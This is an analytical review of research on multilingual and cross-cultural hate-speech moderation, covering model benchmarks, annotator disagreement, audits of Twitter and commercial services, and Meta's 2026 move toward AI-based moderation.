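Ng and colleagues gave 12 models a short definition of hate speech and asked them to label each post as hateful or not. Nine were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The other three were OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. All 12 came out between June 2024 and January 2025 and are well behind the models of late 2026.

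The best model was o3-mini, with F1 scores of 89 in Indonesian, 88 in Vietnamese, 83 in Tagalog and 80 in Thai. The four strongest models overall scored lowest in Thai, and the other eight scored lowest in Tagalog. The study didn't include the same test in standard English, so it can't show how much protection users lose by writing in one of these languages.

The individual tests show which mistakes led to these scores. The next table gives the results of three of the 22 tests for the models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

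| Test | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog, implied hate caught | 88% | 84% | 38% |
| Tagalog, condemnations that quote hate allowed | 14% | 19% | 55% |
| Tagalog, neutral mentions of a group allowed | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Thai, implied hate caught | 85% | 88% | 43% |
| Thai, condemnations that quote hate allowed | 32% | 17% | 52% |
| Thai, neutral mentions of a group allowed | 86% | 79% | 98% |
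| Vietnamese, implied hate caught | 91% | 81% | 57% |
| Vietnamese, condemnations that quote hate allowed | 15% | 11% | 28% |
| Vietnamese, neutral mentions of a group allowed | 93% | 90% | 100% |

DeepSeek almost never flagged a neutral mention of a group, but it missed more than half of the implied hate in Tagalog and Thai. It also caught only 15% of the Thai hate speech that used a slur, compared with 82% for o3-mini. The slur test had about a dozen posts or fewer in Tagalog and Vietnamese after filtering, too few for a comparison. A platform that used DeepSeek's model to moderate Thai would receive few complaints about wrongful removals, but many Thai users would see abuse stay up.

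The other two models made the opposite mistake. They caught most of the hate but also flagged the large majority of posts that quoted hate to condemn it. One Indonesian test post, for example, says that statements like "[group] are scum" are deeply hurtful. Flagging such posts silences people defending the group, often its own members. Even DeepSeek flagged nearly half of these condemnations in Tagalog and Thai, and almost three-quarters in Vietnamese.

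The percentages are less precise than they look. Each of these tests had more than 200 posts per language before filtering, but the posts came from only about ten sentences with different groups inserted, so a model's error on one sentence can repeat across about 20 posts.

### Fine-tuning on posts in the same languages

Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned the nine open models on up to 5,000 labelled posts from each language's existing datasets. F1 rose for all nine models in Vietnamese and for eight in Tagalog. The largest gain in Tagalog, from 58 to 74, was for a Llama model that AI Singapore had already adapted with text from the region. Gemma, the strongest of the nine in most languages before fine-tuning, reached 89 in Vietnamese, slightly above o3-mini's score without fine-tuning.

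In Indonesian, however, F1 fell for six of the nine models, in one case by 10 points. Ng and colleagues suggest that the Indonesian training set contained too few hateful posts (29%). But they also tested Mandarin, using an earlier collection from Singapore, and F1 fell for seven models even though half of the training posts were hateful, so a shortage of hateful posts can't fully explain the declines. Many of the Mandarin tests disguise hateful words, for instance by splitting characters into parts, and ordinary training posts may contain few such tricks.

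Fine-tuning also made several models better at recognising condemnations of hate, but they often still got fewer than half right. The training posts probably included few such condemnations, and adding some might help, as with harmless mentions of "gay".

Pangea, one of the open models, was trained on all the tested languages except Tagalog. It scored lowest of the 12 models in Tagalog, at 54, and gained 14 points from fine-tuning. This fits the idea that missing pretraining text causes poor moderation, but Pangea also scored lowest in Thai, which its training included, so some of its weakness must have another cause.

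Ng and colleagues deliberately kept most test sentences in a single language and left mixed-language posts for future work, but many people in the region mix languages when they write. Many Filipinos, for example, switch between Tagalog and English within a sentence, and some users mix languages to avoid moderation. A model could therefore pass every Tagalog test in the collection and still miss an insult that is half in English.

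## Comparisons of human judgement across cultures and communities

Fine-tuning on labelled posts relies on the assumption that each post has a correct label. This holds when an annotator who doesn't know African American English (AAE) mistakes praise for an insult, because someone who knows the dialect can correct the mistake. But two annotators may understand a post equally well and still disagree about whether it is hateful. If people from different cultures tend to disagree in this way, no single set of labels can match everyone's judgement, and a developer has to choose whose judgement the model should learn.

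### Classifiers trained in one culture and tested on another

In *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, Lee, Jung and Oh (2023) fine-tuned separate classifiers on Korean, English and Arabic posts. They then machine-translated each test set into the other two languages. The table shows the share of hateful posts that each classifier missed.

| Original language of the posts | Korean classifier | English classifier | Arabic classifier |
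|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 32% | 76% | 91% |
| English | 77% | 18% | 91% |
| Arabic | 90% | 83% | 39% |

The classifiers wrongly flagged at most 5% of the harmless translated posts, so their main error was missing hateful ones. One reason is that the datasets cover different targets. The English classifier missed more than 85% of the Korean posts attacking Chinese people, who are a common target in the Korean dataset but a rare one in the English dataset. The Korean classifier missed 18%. The English dataset does contain many posts attacking Black people, and the English classifier missed 32% of the translated Korean posts attacking them, close to the Korean classifier's 27%. That small gap suggests that bad translation wasn't the main problem, although only about 70% of the translations that the researchers checked by hand kept the original meaning.

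The researchers also infer that standards differ between cultures. The Arabic classifier missed at least 95% of the Korean hate speech against women and men, even though gender was the subject of nearly half of the hate speech in its own training data. However, the classifier may simply have learned to flag very little. Only about 11% of the Arabic test posts were hateful, compared with 31% of the Korean and 41% of the English ones, and the training sets may have had similar proportions.

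In *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, Ferrara (2026) also found that language communities differed more in whom they attacked than in how or why, based on 1.76 million comments from Singapore. However, language models labelled the comments, and different models agreed poorly on which were hateful (agreement was at best about 0.42, where 1 would be perfect).

Comparisons between languages can't isolate the effect of culture, because language and culture change together. Bokaei and colleagues found that linguistic similarity best predicted successful transfer, and they suggest parallel datasets that hold linguistic similarity constant.

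### The same English posts in five countries

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called CREHate by asking people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to judge the same 1,580 English posts. They took 980 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a mostly American collection. They found the other 600 by searching Reddit and YouTube discussions in the other four countries for words that local people had suggested. Five annotators from each country judged every post, and the majority in each country decided its label.

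All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. These figures include many posts that everyone considered harmless. At least one country labelled 1,057 posts hateful. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which reuses the dataset, reports that all five countries labelled 365 posts hateful, only about a third of that total.

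Most of the disagreement between countries would probably have occurred without any cultural difference. Two panels of five drawn at random from each post's 25 annotators agreed on about 81% of posts, only two points more than the average pair of countries. A panel of five is so small that replacing its members changes many verdicts, regardless of where the new members live. The two-point difference is still too large to be chance, and agreement between Singapore and South Africa was about seven points lower than between the random panels.

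The countries' panels also differed in age and recruitment. About 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. The researchers recruited through one website in the United States, another in Singapore and a third elsewhere. They asked annotators to think about how others of their nationality would judge a post, so the labels partly record guesses about compatriots. Lee and colleagues report that countries agreed less when an index of cultural distance put them further apart (a correlation of −0.66). But nearly all the variation in that index is between Singapore and the other four countries. South Africa is the closest of those four to Singapore on the index, yet South Africa and Singapore agreed least.

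To find out why labels differed between countries, three of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They judged that 47% required local knowledge, such as the name of a South African political party. In those posts, the likely causes of disagreement they identified most often were sarcasm (30%) and strong opinions on divisive topics such as politics (31%). In the other posts, the most common were sarcasm (37%), divisive topics (19%) and swearing (16%). These are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators to explain their labels.

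A country's label can differ from the view of the people under attack. One post called the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". The Australian and British panels labelled it hateful, but the Singaporean panel did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore and nearly all are Muslim, but only 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim. If the annotators shared the work evenly, the Singaporean panel had no Muslim members for about three-quarters of the posts.

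Lee and colleagues also tested five language models without fine-tuning on CREHate. The next table shows how often each model matched a country's label on posts where all five of that country's annotators agreed.

| Model | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 92.8% | 87.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 85.1% |
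| Orca 2 | 81.9% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 80.6% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| OPT-IML | 81.0% | 77.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

The researchers conclude that models tend to match labels from the United States, Britain and Australia best. This is clearest for GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, whose agreement with American labels was eight points higher than with Singaporean ones. But GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 matched American labels least, so the pattern isn't general. The scores for each country also cover different posts, because each country's annotators were unanimous on different ones.

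### Beliefs and ratings within one country

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied disagreement among Americans. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained ordinary swearing.

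Annotators' beliefs strongly predicted how they rated the anti-Black posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. People who thought hate speech did serious harm gave higher ratings (0.53), and people who valued the freedom to offend gave lower ones (−0.47).

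For the AAE posts, the correlation with racist beliefs was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. Five posts are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that recruiting Black annotators might not by itself remove annotators' errors on AAE. Not every Black American speaks the dialect, and those who do may have different opinions of it.

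In a second study, which was closer to how datasets are usually built, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and racist than liberals did. The association with conservatism was more than twice as strong for racism ratings of posts containing the N-word ending in "-a".

Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those given by people who scored low. Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study, and the difference between the two correlations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

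### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five annotators label the "Good morning sweetheart" comment. Four consider it harmless, but the fifth, a woman who has received dozens like it, considers it harassment. After a majority vote, the dataset contains only the label "acceptable", and fine-tuning penalises the classifier for assigning any probability to "harassment".

Now suppose one person in five shares her view, and the developer picks five annotators at random for each such comment. Her view wins only when at least three of them hold it, which has a probability of

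10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A view that 20% of people hold determines fewer than 6% of the labels. Hiring more annotators makes this worse, and with 25 per comment the share falls below 0.1%.

The developer could instead follow Sap and colleagues' recommendation and train the model to predict the share of annotators who object, which is 0.2 here. This preserves information about the annotators' disagreement, but the platform still has to use it when deciding what to remove. If it removes only comments with a predicted share above 0.5, the woman gets the same result as before.

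*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines real annotators' votes in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. About 43% of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Classifiers were more than 22 points less accurate on disputed posts than on undisputed ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a close vote could easily have gone the other way with different annotators. The "minority" in the title also means whoever was outvoted, who needn't belong to a minority group.

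### Whose judgements models find hard to predict

Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, looked for bias in models' uncertainty as well as their accuracy. They ran 11 models on SBIC, which has about three annotations per post, and CREHate, which has about 27. Eight were classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned, and three were larger models that the team prompted.

Their measure starts from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and a given label. Suppose a model gives a post a 90% probability of being hateful. Its Brier score is 0.01 if the label is "hateful" and 0.81 if it is not. For each annotation, the researchers subtracted the score for the majority label from the score for the annotator's own label. An annotator who called this post harmless, against the majority, gets 0.80, and one who voted with the majority gets 0. The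 researchers then counted how often the result was negative, zero or positive, and compared each group with all annotators:

divergence = Σ *P*(*i*) × log [ *P*(*i*) ÷ *Q*(*i*) ]

Here *i* runs over the three outcomes, *P* is their distribution across all annotators, and *Q* is their distribution within one group. A group whose annotations resemble everyone's has a divergence near 0.

The researchers conclude that most models are least certain about labels from non-white annotators. On SBIC, both non-white groups had a higher divergence than both white groups for 10 of the 11 models. But on CREHate, non-white men had the lowest divergence of any group for 10 of the 11. The remaining model's five CREHate figures may be a copying error, because they are identical to another model's figures on SBIC.

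The make-up of the datasets could explain the reversal. A group that supplies most of the annotations will almost automatically resemble the total. In CREHate, roughly half of the annotations came from non-white people, mostly in Singapore and South Africa. If SBIC's annotators were mostly white, its non-white groups would stand out more regardless of the model. Also, most of the differences are only a few thousandths, and counting just the sign of each result ignores how confident the model was. Urbinati and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from pretraining text that represents non-white people poorly, but they didn't test this.

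Accuracy gave a different picture. In 15 of 22 comparisons, the models predicted women's labels better than men's.

### Keeping each country's labels separate

If people in different countries judge posts differently, a developer could train on all their labels without merging them. Lee and colleagues tried this on CREHate with seven small language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and HateBERT. They fine-tuned a separate version of each model on each country's labels, then trained joint models on all five sets. The joint models had either a separate output for each country or a tag at the start of each post naming the country whose label the model should predict. The table shows the macro F1 for each country's labels, averaged over the seven models.

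| Country's labels | That country's labels only | Joint, separate outputs | Joint, country tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 70.7 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Britain | 70.1 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| Singapore | 66.3 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| United States | 69.0 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| South Africa | 69.8 | 72.1 | 70.3 |

Joint training helped every country on average. The largest gain for any one model was 8.2 points, but country tags lowered the score in 7 of the 35 combinations of model and country. The test set had only about 237 posts, so each post accounts for roughly 0.4 points.

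The joint models learned from five times as many labels, which could explain much of the gain. The study also includes no model trained on one label pooled from all 25 annotators, which is what a platform with a single standard would use. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much a country gains from having its own labels.

Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, tried to predict each annotator's verdict. CREHate records eight facts about each annotator, such as religion, gender and education. Their method lists every combination of a person's attributes ("American", "Christian", "American Christian" and so on) and learns a numerical representation of each from the labels of everyone who shares it. It then combines these representations with the text of the post.

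The method predicted 77.4% of verdicts correctly. Without information about the annotators' backgrounds, its accuracy was 76.2%, so that information added about one point. BERT, fine-tuned with the same background details as tags, reached 76.4%, and GPT-5 reached 71.1% with prompting alone.

Cai and Zafarani doubt that even this small gain came from learning about culture. They tested a simplified version of the model on the phrase "These disgusting" followed by "female" or "male". If the model had learned how groups perceive attacks on themselves, it should have predicted that women would object more to the "female" version and men to the "male" version. Instead, it predicted that women would object more to both. Cai and Zafarani note that this prediction would be right if women are more sensitive to such language, which they may be.

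### Looking up a community's own explanations

A platform can also give a model a community's knowledge with each post, without changing the model's weights. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) built such a system for two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Chakma, an Indigenous people. Over a month, 11 members of each community shared posts they found insensitive and explained why, citing scripture, rights documents and their own experience. They produced 132 examples, 53 from the Hindu participants and 79 from the Chakma.

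The system uses retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches the collection for the passages most similar to a new post and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 then writes feedback on the post. The community can add or change an explanation without retraining anything, and users can trace the feedback to its source.

In one example, people wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Chakma live, and a Bengali user told them they didn't know how little they knew. Without retrieval, GPT-4 flagged nothing wrong with this post. With retrieval, it labelled the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. An expert on Indigenous rights preferred the second answer. But GPT-4 failed to flag a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in another post, with or without retrieval.

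In a small evaluation, two experts, one from each community, reviewed feedback on ten posts. Fifteen users then chose the most useful of five styles of feedback, such as that of a teacher or a judge, and their preferences varied with ethnicity but not with religion. That test compared styles, so it doesn't show whether users preferred feedback with retrieval. A statistical test showed that retrieval changed GPT-4's wording, but that doesn't mean the feedback improved.

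Das and colleagues also took the test posts from the collection the system searched, so it could find the post under review along with the explanation of what was wrong with it. Because community members had chosen every post as insensitive, a system that flagged everything would have looked perfect. A fair test would use new posts and include harmless ones about the same subjects.

### One standard or several

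Separate labels and community collections are useful only if a platform lets communities' judgements affect its decisions. There are good arguments for keeping a single standard instead. The same post gets the same verdict everywhere, users can learn the rule in advance, and outsiders can measure errors against one reference. With separate standards, the platform would have to choose between two when a Singaporean comments on a South African's video. Separate standards may also look like favouritism. Das and colleagues describe an earlier study of Quora, a question-and-answer site, in which Bengali Hindus and Bengali Muslims each accused the moderators of favouring the other group.

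A global standard can also protect a minority when most people in its country are prejudiced against it, because annotators from that country will label the prejudice as normal. The Singaporean panel's judgement of the Malay post may be an example, and the American ratings of anti-Black posts show how much such labels can depend on annotators' beliefs.

The main argument against a single standard is that applying it evenly enforces its writer's norms on everyone else. A rule against remarks about body weight treats all users alike, yet it removes a remark that an aunt in Nairobi means as a compliment, while most Americans lose nothing they value. Das and colleagues argue that platforms rarely try to include minorities when they define harm. If so, enforcing those definitions consistently repeats the exclusion.

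Annotators still have to use judgement when they have a written definition. CREHate's annotators all read the same definition of hate speech, but they were told to apply it from their own cultural perspective, which encouraged them to differ. Sap and colleagues point out that annotators for some older datasets had detailed definitions and still produced labels biased against African American English.

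Some of these conflicts arise because platforms lack local knowledge. Many Indigenous people in Bangladesh find the word *upojati*, literally "sub-nation", offensive. A global rule against ethnic slurs can cover it once the platform knows this, so a collection like Mod-Guide's would be useful even under a single standard. An ordinary rule against inciting vandalism would also cover a post in that collection that offered to help break Hindu idols. But another post stated that Hindus should not worship idols, which is a sincere religious belief for many Muslims and an insult to many Hindus. More local knowledge would not settle whose view should prevail.

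Members of a community disagree with one another, so leaving moderation decisions to the community doesn't settle them. The Hindu expert who reviewed Mod-Guide noted that some schools of Hinduism reject idols. Most of the project's Hindu participants came from underprivileged castes, which the researchers valued because it helped balance upper-caste interpretations, but other Hindus might have written different explanations. In CREHate, Cai and Zafarani found that Singaporeans agreed with one another less often than they agreed with Americans. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that agreement will be low even within the communities the slurs target.

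Which community members label the posts can matter as much as which community they come from. Wong's two classifiers of anti-LGBTQ+ posts, one trained on community members' labels and the other on crowdworkers', disagreed about which countries had more of these posts, but labels from a different group of community members might have led to a third result. If a platform keeps only the majority label from each community, it overrides dissenters within that community, just as a global vote overrides the community. Keeping every annotator's label, with some information about who gave it, would at least let the platform see whether a disagreement is between communities or within one.

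## Observation of deployed moderation systems

Tests on collected posts can show what a model gets wrong, but not how often it makes those errors on a real platform, where the mix of posts, the threshold and the human reviewers all affect the result. The platform's own staff can measure this best, because they can compare the model's scores with annotators' labels on live posts, but they rarely publish the results.

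### Twitter's audit of its own classifier

In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited Twitter's English "marginal abuse" model, which scored every English tweet for hostility that fell short of breaking the rules. Twitter didn't recommend tweets above a certain score to people who didn't follow the author. It also used the score to help rank replies, but not to remove anything. Users whose harmless tweets scored too high therefore lost readers, and may never have noticed.

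Reliable data on users' race or sexuality is hard for a company to get and risky to hold, so the team started from the moderation model's mistakes instead. They picked out the false positives among tweets that annotators had labelled, then trained a simple linear model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive. The linear model gave each of 6,313 words a weight, and the team examined the 350 with the highest weights.

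Many of the words on the list were identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf". Others were insults that their targets sometimes reclaim, such as "slut" and the N-word, or words people use to object to prejudice, such as "racist" and "privileged". The list also included "Palestine", "Ethiopia" and "Afghanistan", which an auditor using a ready-made list of identity terms would probably have missed.

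The audit is better evidence about which words appeared in wrongly flagged tweets than about how people used those words. The team sorted the words into categories by hand and doesn't report checking the tweets behind each one. "Fat" is in the reclaimed speech category, for example, but some of the wrongly flagged tweets containing it may have been about food. The method also treats the majority label of five annotators as correct, so it probably missed some over-flagging of African American English (AAE). Yee and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are likely to be biased.

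They traced part of the problem to how Twitter chose its training tweets. About a quarter of the 515,000 tweets were chosen because the current model had scored them highly or users were likely to report them, and annotators labelled 30% of these abusive. The rest were a random sample weighted by views, and only 2% of them were labelled abusive. Abusive tweets containing a word like "gay" were therefore overrepresented, and each model's mistakes affected the next model's training data.

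To correct this, the team added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained the over-penalised words, leaving out political and sexual terms. They then measured the probability that an abusive tweet without a given word scored higher than a harmless tweet with it, which would ideally be 1 for every word. The gap between the best and worst words fell from 0.32 to 0.26, but that gap depends on only two words. The standard deviation across all the words hardly changed, going from 0.063 to 0.062. Scores improved for some words and fell for others, and the team couldn't find out why. Overall performance fell very slightly.

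This result is disappointing because the remedy seemed promising in the controlled experiments. One possible reason is that annotators labelled roughly 18% of the added tweets abusive, according to the paper's counts, about twice the share in the original training data. The new tweets may have done little to weaken the link between some of the words and abuse. Adding only tweets that members of the group had confirmed as harmless would be a stronger test.

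### Commercial moderation services

Outsiders can't repeat Twitter's audit, but they can pay to send posts to the moderation services that companies sell to smaller sites. For *Lost in Moderation*, researchers sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets labeled for hate speech or toxicity. The table gives the results for comments from news sites, where the abuse is mostly explicit, and for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains more implied prejudice.

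| Service | News comments, false positives | News comments, false negatives | SBIC, false positives | SBIC, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Measured error rates like these are unusual among the evidence on systems in commercial use. They depend on the threshold, but a different threshold wouldn't make Google's service perform well. On the news comments, it gave the toxic comment the higher score in only about two-thirds of pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. Perspective's good result on the same comments may overstate its accuracy, because its developer, Jigsaw, also published that dataset. Perspective did much worse on SBIC.

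Some differences between groups were large. In a dataset of mostly machine-written statements, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The researchers also swapped terms for majority groups with terms for minorities in otherwise identical sentences. Using "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than terms for white people, but a service that associates a group less with hate may also miss more of the hate against it.

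Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of each service's mistakes, reclaimed language for up to 10%, and counterspeech (replies that challenge hate) for 6% to 9%. These percentages are shares of the mistakes, not error rates. If only 1% of the harmless posts in a dataset are in a dialect, a service could wrongly flag all of them and dialect would still account for a small share of its mistakes. The two researchers also thought that up to 13% of a service's "false positives" were in fact hateful, so some of the measured errors are labeling errors.

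The study tested only English, and the services may have changed since 2024. It also examined only the scores the services returned, and a site that buys a service may have a person review flagged posts before removing any.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

The closest thing to an independent inspection of a large platform is a review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR after the Oversight Board recommended one. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) covers a month of protests, rocket fire and airstrikes. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, read individual cases and saw internal data on removals.

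BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and that its systems had detected far more potentially violating content in Arabic. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the crisis, so more Hebrew abuse stayed up. BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta had intended to treat Arabic and Hebrew speakers differently.

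The review publishes no error rates. BSR had no data on how much content in each language broke the rules, and said the internal data wasn't good enough to disclose. A per-user comparison can't replace an error rate, because it also depends on how much each group posts. Suppose a system wrongly removes 2% of acceptable posts in both languages, and each group has 1,000 users. If users in one group each write 30 acceptable posts about the conflict and users in the other each write 10, the first group loses 600 posts and the second loses 200.

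BSR suggested two ways dialect could have caused errors. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because reviewers who didn't know the dialect had labeled some of its training data. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke other dialects. Both explanations are plausible, but BSR presented them as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

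Two other problems had little to do with language, and a perfect language model for Palestinian Arabic would not have prevented them. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations draws on US terrorism lists, and it had no exception for praising Hamas in its role as the government of Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the policy when they discussed their own politics, and the penalties were severe. Separately, a contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa after copying terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al Aqsa Brigade. Users also put that hashtag on posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

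Meta (2025), its final update on the review, reports that the company launched a system in November 2024 that detects Arabic dialects and sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand them. The company expects this to reduce errors but gives no before-and-after figures. It also decided not to track how much content attacks particular groups, such as Jews, Muslims or gay people, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without this tracking, Meta can't easily tell whether abuse against one group is more likely to stay up than abuse against another.

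### Reports from users and moderators

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compare the results in *Content Moderation in the Global South*. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed moderators, company staff and activists.

| Language group | Users who said a platform had removed or restricted their content |
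|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% |
| Quechua | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% |

The report lists these figures under moderation errors, but some of the removals may have been correct. Kiswahili users gave breaking the rules as a main reason for their own removals. The figures also depend on how much people post. If a platform wrongly removes one post in 1,000, someone who writes 100 posts has about a 10% chance of losing at least one, and someone who writes 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Some respondents in the Quechua group posted only in Spanish, and the survey had no English-speaking group for comparison. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how people experience moderation than of its accuracy.

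The interviews are more useful because they show how mistakes happen. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) draws on interviews with moderators and with current and former staff of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X. Companies assigned moderators content from anywhere in the Arab world, although everyday words differ between neighbouring countries. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. In East Africa, Kenyans did most of the Kiswahili moderation, and few moderators were Tanzanian. Some moderators of Tamil content saw only an English machine translation and were not told the original language.

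Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds per item, which is little time to work out an unfamiliar idiom.

In the Quechua interviews, users believed that platforms suppressed their posts about Indigenous rights. But former moderators said that harmful Quechua posts stayed up because the policy, translated from English through Spanish, had no equivalent for the words in them. Some people posted in Quechua because they had noticed that platforms often did not moderate it. A low removal rate in a language can therefore mean that platforms are not moderating posts in that language.

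Some complaints were about policies. Tamil users said that US platforms ignored caste-based harassment because their rules didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. TikTok adapted more of its rules to local norms, allowing Kenyan but not Tanzanian users to post about khat, a stimulant plant. Two Kiswahili posts with the same words could therefore get different verdicts even if the moderation system understood both correctly.

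### Meta's change in 2026

Companies are now replacing many of these moderators with large language models. In May 2025, Meta said such models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Meta was also using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident the posts broke no rule. This saves reviewers time, but if a model misreads an insult as harmless, they won't see it unless someone reports it.

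The larger change came in March 2026, when Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. People would still decide the most consequential cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

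The 98% figure measures coverage, not accuracy. It also counts people rather than languages, and many people speak more than one. A Quechua speaker who also speaks Spanish could count as covered even if the system understood no Quechua, though Meta doesn't explain how it counted. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, describes the figure as covering 98% of the languages spoken online, which would be a much stronger claim.

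Meta's early test results cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. For sexual solicitation, the new system caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta published no results for hate speech and did not break down any results by language. The claim about slang may be true, since current models recognize far more slang than the classifiers they are replacing, but Meta published no test of it.

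Besides warning about bias, the co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. In October 2026, the Oversight Board began its own research into moderation with language models. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so the value of its report to outsiders will depend on how much data it can publish.

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, adds that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. If some of those reviewers didn't know the dialect they were judging, the new models could learn their mistakes, as BSR suspected the Arabic classifier had. A model that already handles the dialect well might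 learn fewer of them, but nobody outside Meta can check.

In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported Meta employees' complaints that the company's AI moderation systems struggle outside English. The employees also said that the systems remove posts they shouldn't, as Harrison Dupré recounts. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage saying that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The *Financial Times* had reported the same two figures in June, so either the results hadn't changed or the tests weren't very recent.

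### Why the average doesn't answer the employees

Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of test posts, 900 of them in widely spoken languages and 100 in less-resourced ones. The new system could produce exactly the improvement Meta describes while doing much worse in the second group:

| Language of the posts | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by the new system | Change |
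|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Less-resourced | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

The numbers are invented, and the opposite pattern is also possible. A large model might help most in languages where Meta previously had no classifier and few reviewers. The average is consistent with both patterns. Meta hasn't said which policies the tests covered, so the average could also combine large gains on scams with losses on hate speech.

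The comparison with human moderators is less reassuring in some languages. If a Tunisian moderator is guessing at posts from the Gulf, a system can make 13% fewer mistakes than that moderator and still perform poorly. Meta also hasn't said whose labels it used to count the mistakes.

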